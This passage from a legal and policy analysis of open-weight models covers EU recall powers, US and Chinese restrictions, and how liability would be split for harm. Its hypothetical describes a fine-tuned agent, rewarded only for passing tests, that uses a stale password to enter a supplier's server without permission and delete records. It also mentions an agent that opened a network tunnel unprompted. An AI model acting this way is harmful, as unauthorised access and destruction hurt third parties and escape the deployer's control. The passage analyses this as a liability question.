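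### How an EU recall would work

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines recall only for AI *systems*, as a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider or an end to its use. If the same meaning applies to models, a provider of open weights could comply by making a serious effort, even if most copies survived.

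To withdraw ROME, its team would have to take down its own files, ask Hugging Face to remove or flag the seven quantised versions, write to their owners and publish the hashes. It would then have to ask everyone else to delete their copies, and nobody could check whether they had. Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission probably couldn't send the same request to a volunteer who had only quantised the model. National authorities can also order companies to withdraw or disable AI systems that present a risk. Such an order could stop a product that runs on ROME, but not a copy on a private laptop.

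The Commission has been able to enforce these rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. There seems to have been no public case of a recall, withdrawal or restriction under Article 93 in the first four months. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

### The American debate in July 2026

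American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers among the options. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials also discussed procurement limits and security warnings, and that in 2025 the Commerce Department had examined placing several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. ChinaTechNews expects a listing to block American access to the laboratories' technology. But the Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, so it's less clear that a listing would stop anyone from downloading free weights.

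By late July the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. After industry objections, including the open letter described earlier, the administration dropped the idea for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla says Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

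At a meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the new voluntary testing scheme would leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government could include them later if their capabilities improved sharply.

The government did restrict its own use of these models. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a reposted blog article, says the department signed the order on 24 July and published it on 19 October. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* confirms the order exists.

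Congress is considering wider limits. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The ban would also cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. ROME and its quantised versions would probably be covered, both because an Alibaba-affiliated team built ROME and because it is a derivative of Qwen3.

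| American measure | Status | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | No listing by 15 October 2026 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek removal order | In force | Civilian agencies must remove them |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October 2026 | Federal agencies would have to remove them |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill | Proposal as of 15 October 2026 | The Pentagon would have to stop using them |
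| Limits on overseas computing | In force since 19 November 2026 | None |

The last measure affects future models. The Commerce Department now restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from six months to more than a year. A government can enforce a rule on data centres because they are few and hard to hide, but it would have much more trouble finding every copy of a file.

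A ban on derivatives also covers American products. According to Yeni Şafak, a congressional investigation found that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its main model on one from Moonshot. The investigators also had trouble tracking how widely American companies use Chinese models.

#### State laws

California's SB 53 has no exception for open models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. Large developers must also explain how they protect unreleased weights, but the state has no power to recall released ones. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers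 to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies under their control.

### China's draft export controls

China may itself limit future releases. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some very large models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying the controls aim to ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology.

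News reports differ on which models the proposed export controls would cover. According to The Straits Times, they would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats the data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds, and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. ROME is far below both the parameter and training-operation thresholds.

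The draft rules would continue to exempt technology that is already public, so they wouldn't recall models whose weights have already been published. Some open-source exports could get automatic licences. But developers already have to register covered exports in advance while the ministries finish the rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

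### A break-in by somebody else's fine-tune

Suppose a Californian retailer uses a fine-tuned version of ROME to maintain its website. A hobbyist trained this version on programming tasks, rewarded it only for passing tests and uploaded it to a model hub. The retailer lets the agent run any command and leaves outbound connections open. While repairing a stock feed, the agent finds an old password in the project's files, logs in to a supplier's server without permission and deletes records. The supplier spends $200,000 restoring them.

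| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it probably owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An agent in its project had opened a tunnel unprompted | Put the incident on the model card and measured how often such behaviour recurs | Perhaps damages for failing to warn |
| Fine-tuner | The reward ignored network conduct | Tested the new version and described its training | Perhaps damages for carelessness |
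| Host | The uploader had labelled the model as a ROME derivative | Passed on a warning, if the developer had issued one | Probably nothing before someone notified it of a problem |
| Deployer | The agent had full permissions and an open network | Blocked unlisted addresses and removed the password | Most likely damages for negligence |

The supplier's best claim is against the retailer. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The supplier still has to prove negligence, and some courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The retailer could also argue that the supplier was partly at fault for leaving an old password active. The federal computer crime law allows civil suits over unauthorised access, but only if the access was intentional. It is an open question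 whether a company intends what its agent does on its own initiative.

A claim against ROME's developer would be harder. The supplier couldn't sue for negligent software design under the computer crime law, which excludes such claims. Under ordinary negligence law, it could argue that the developer knew about the tunnel and left it off the model card. The developer would reply that a stranger had retrained the model and that the retailer had removed the restrictions. The supplier would have to show that a warning would have changed what the retailer did. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the disclaimer wouldn't bind the supplier because it never accepted the licence. Even if the supplier won, it might struggle to collect money from a team in China.

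The fine-tuner's liability depends on what a careful hobbyist would have done, and there is no settled standard for that. The host could invoke Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, but courts haven't decided whether it covers model weights.

European law would divide responsibility differently. The fine-tuner would have no obligations as a provider under the AI Act, because the training was so small. But under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and distributes it can count as its manufacturer. The directive covers software from 9 December 2026 but exempts free and open-source software distributed outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a hobbyist like the fine-tuner. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the supplier would have to rely on national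 negligence law. The hub would generally not be liable for illegal content until it learned of it, and would then have to act quickly.

Who pays can also depend on who has money. Suppose a court finds the retailer 60% responsible, the developer 25% and the hobbyist 15%. If each party owes only its own share and the hobbyist can't be found, the supplier loses $30,000. If the law lets the supplier collect everything from any one of them, the retailer may have to pay the full $200,000 and try to recover the other shares from the developer and the hobbyist.

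### Where to place the duties

The deployer is usually the cheapest place to prevent harm. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the retailer's agent does 20,000 tasks a year, makes an unauthorised connection in one task in 10,000, and one such connection in 50 causes a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is then 2 × 0.02 × $200,000, or $8,000 a year. If a firewall rule costs $1,000 to set up and would prevent most of that loss, the retailer should have one.

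The same comparison supports a duty on the developer. If 50 companies use the agent this way, their expected losses total $400,000 a year. If the developer spends $10,000 on a conduct test and publishes the result, and one company in ten adds a firewall rule because of it, that would prevent up to $40,000 of losses a year. The developer also has the only logs of the original incident.

There is a serious objection to making developers liable for everything that follows a release. They earn nothing from most downloads, can't see what strangers do with the weights, and would face more claims the more popular the model became. Universities might stop publishing models, while developers outside the court's reach carried on. A duty to test before release and to disclose known incidents avoids most of these problems, because the developer can fulfil it once for all users. Full liability makes more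 sense if the developer knew of a serious danger and hid it.

Fine-tuners were the last to change the weights, and only they know what examples and rewards they used. But many are volunteers, and a strict duty could lead them to upload anonymously or stop describing their work. It seems reasonable to require a company that sells a fine-tuned agent to test the agent's conduct, and a hobbyist to describe the model accurately and name the exact base version.

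Hosts can reach far more people than any fine-tuner can, and they can often tell from the labels which models have had their refusals removed. But they can't run thousands of conduct tests on every upload, and giving them wide discretion can lead to inconsistent removals. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed several models of Xi while leaving similar ones of Joe Biden online. A narrower duty would be to remove a model after a well-supported notice, publish the reason, and pass the developer's warnings to everyone who has uploaded a declared derivative. In the retailer's case, the hobbyist would have received such a warning, but only if the ROME team had sent one.
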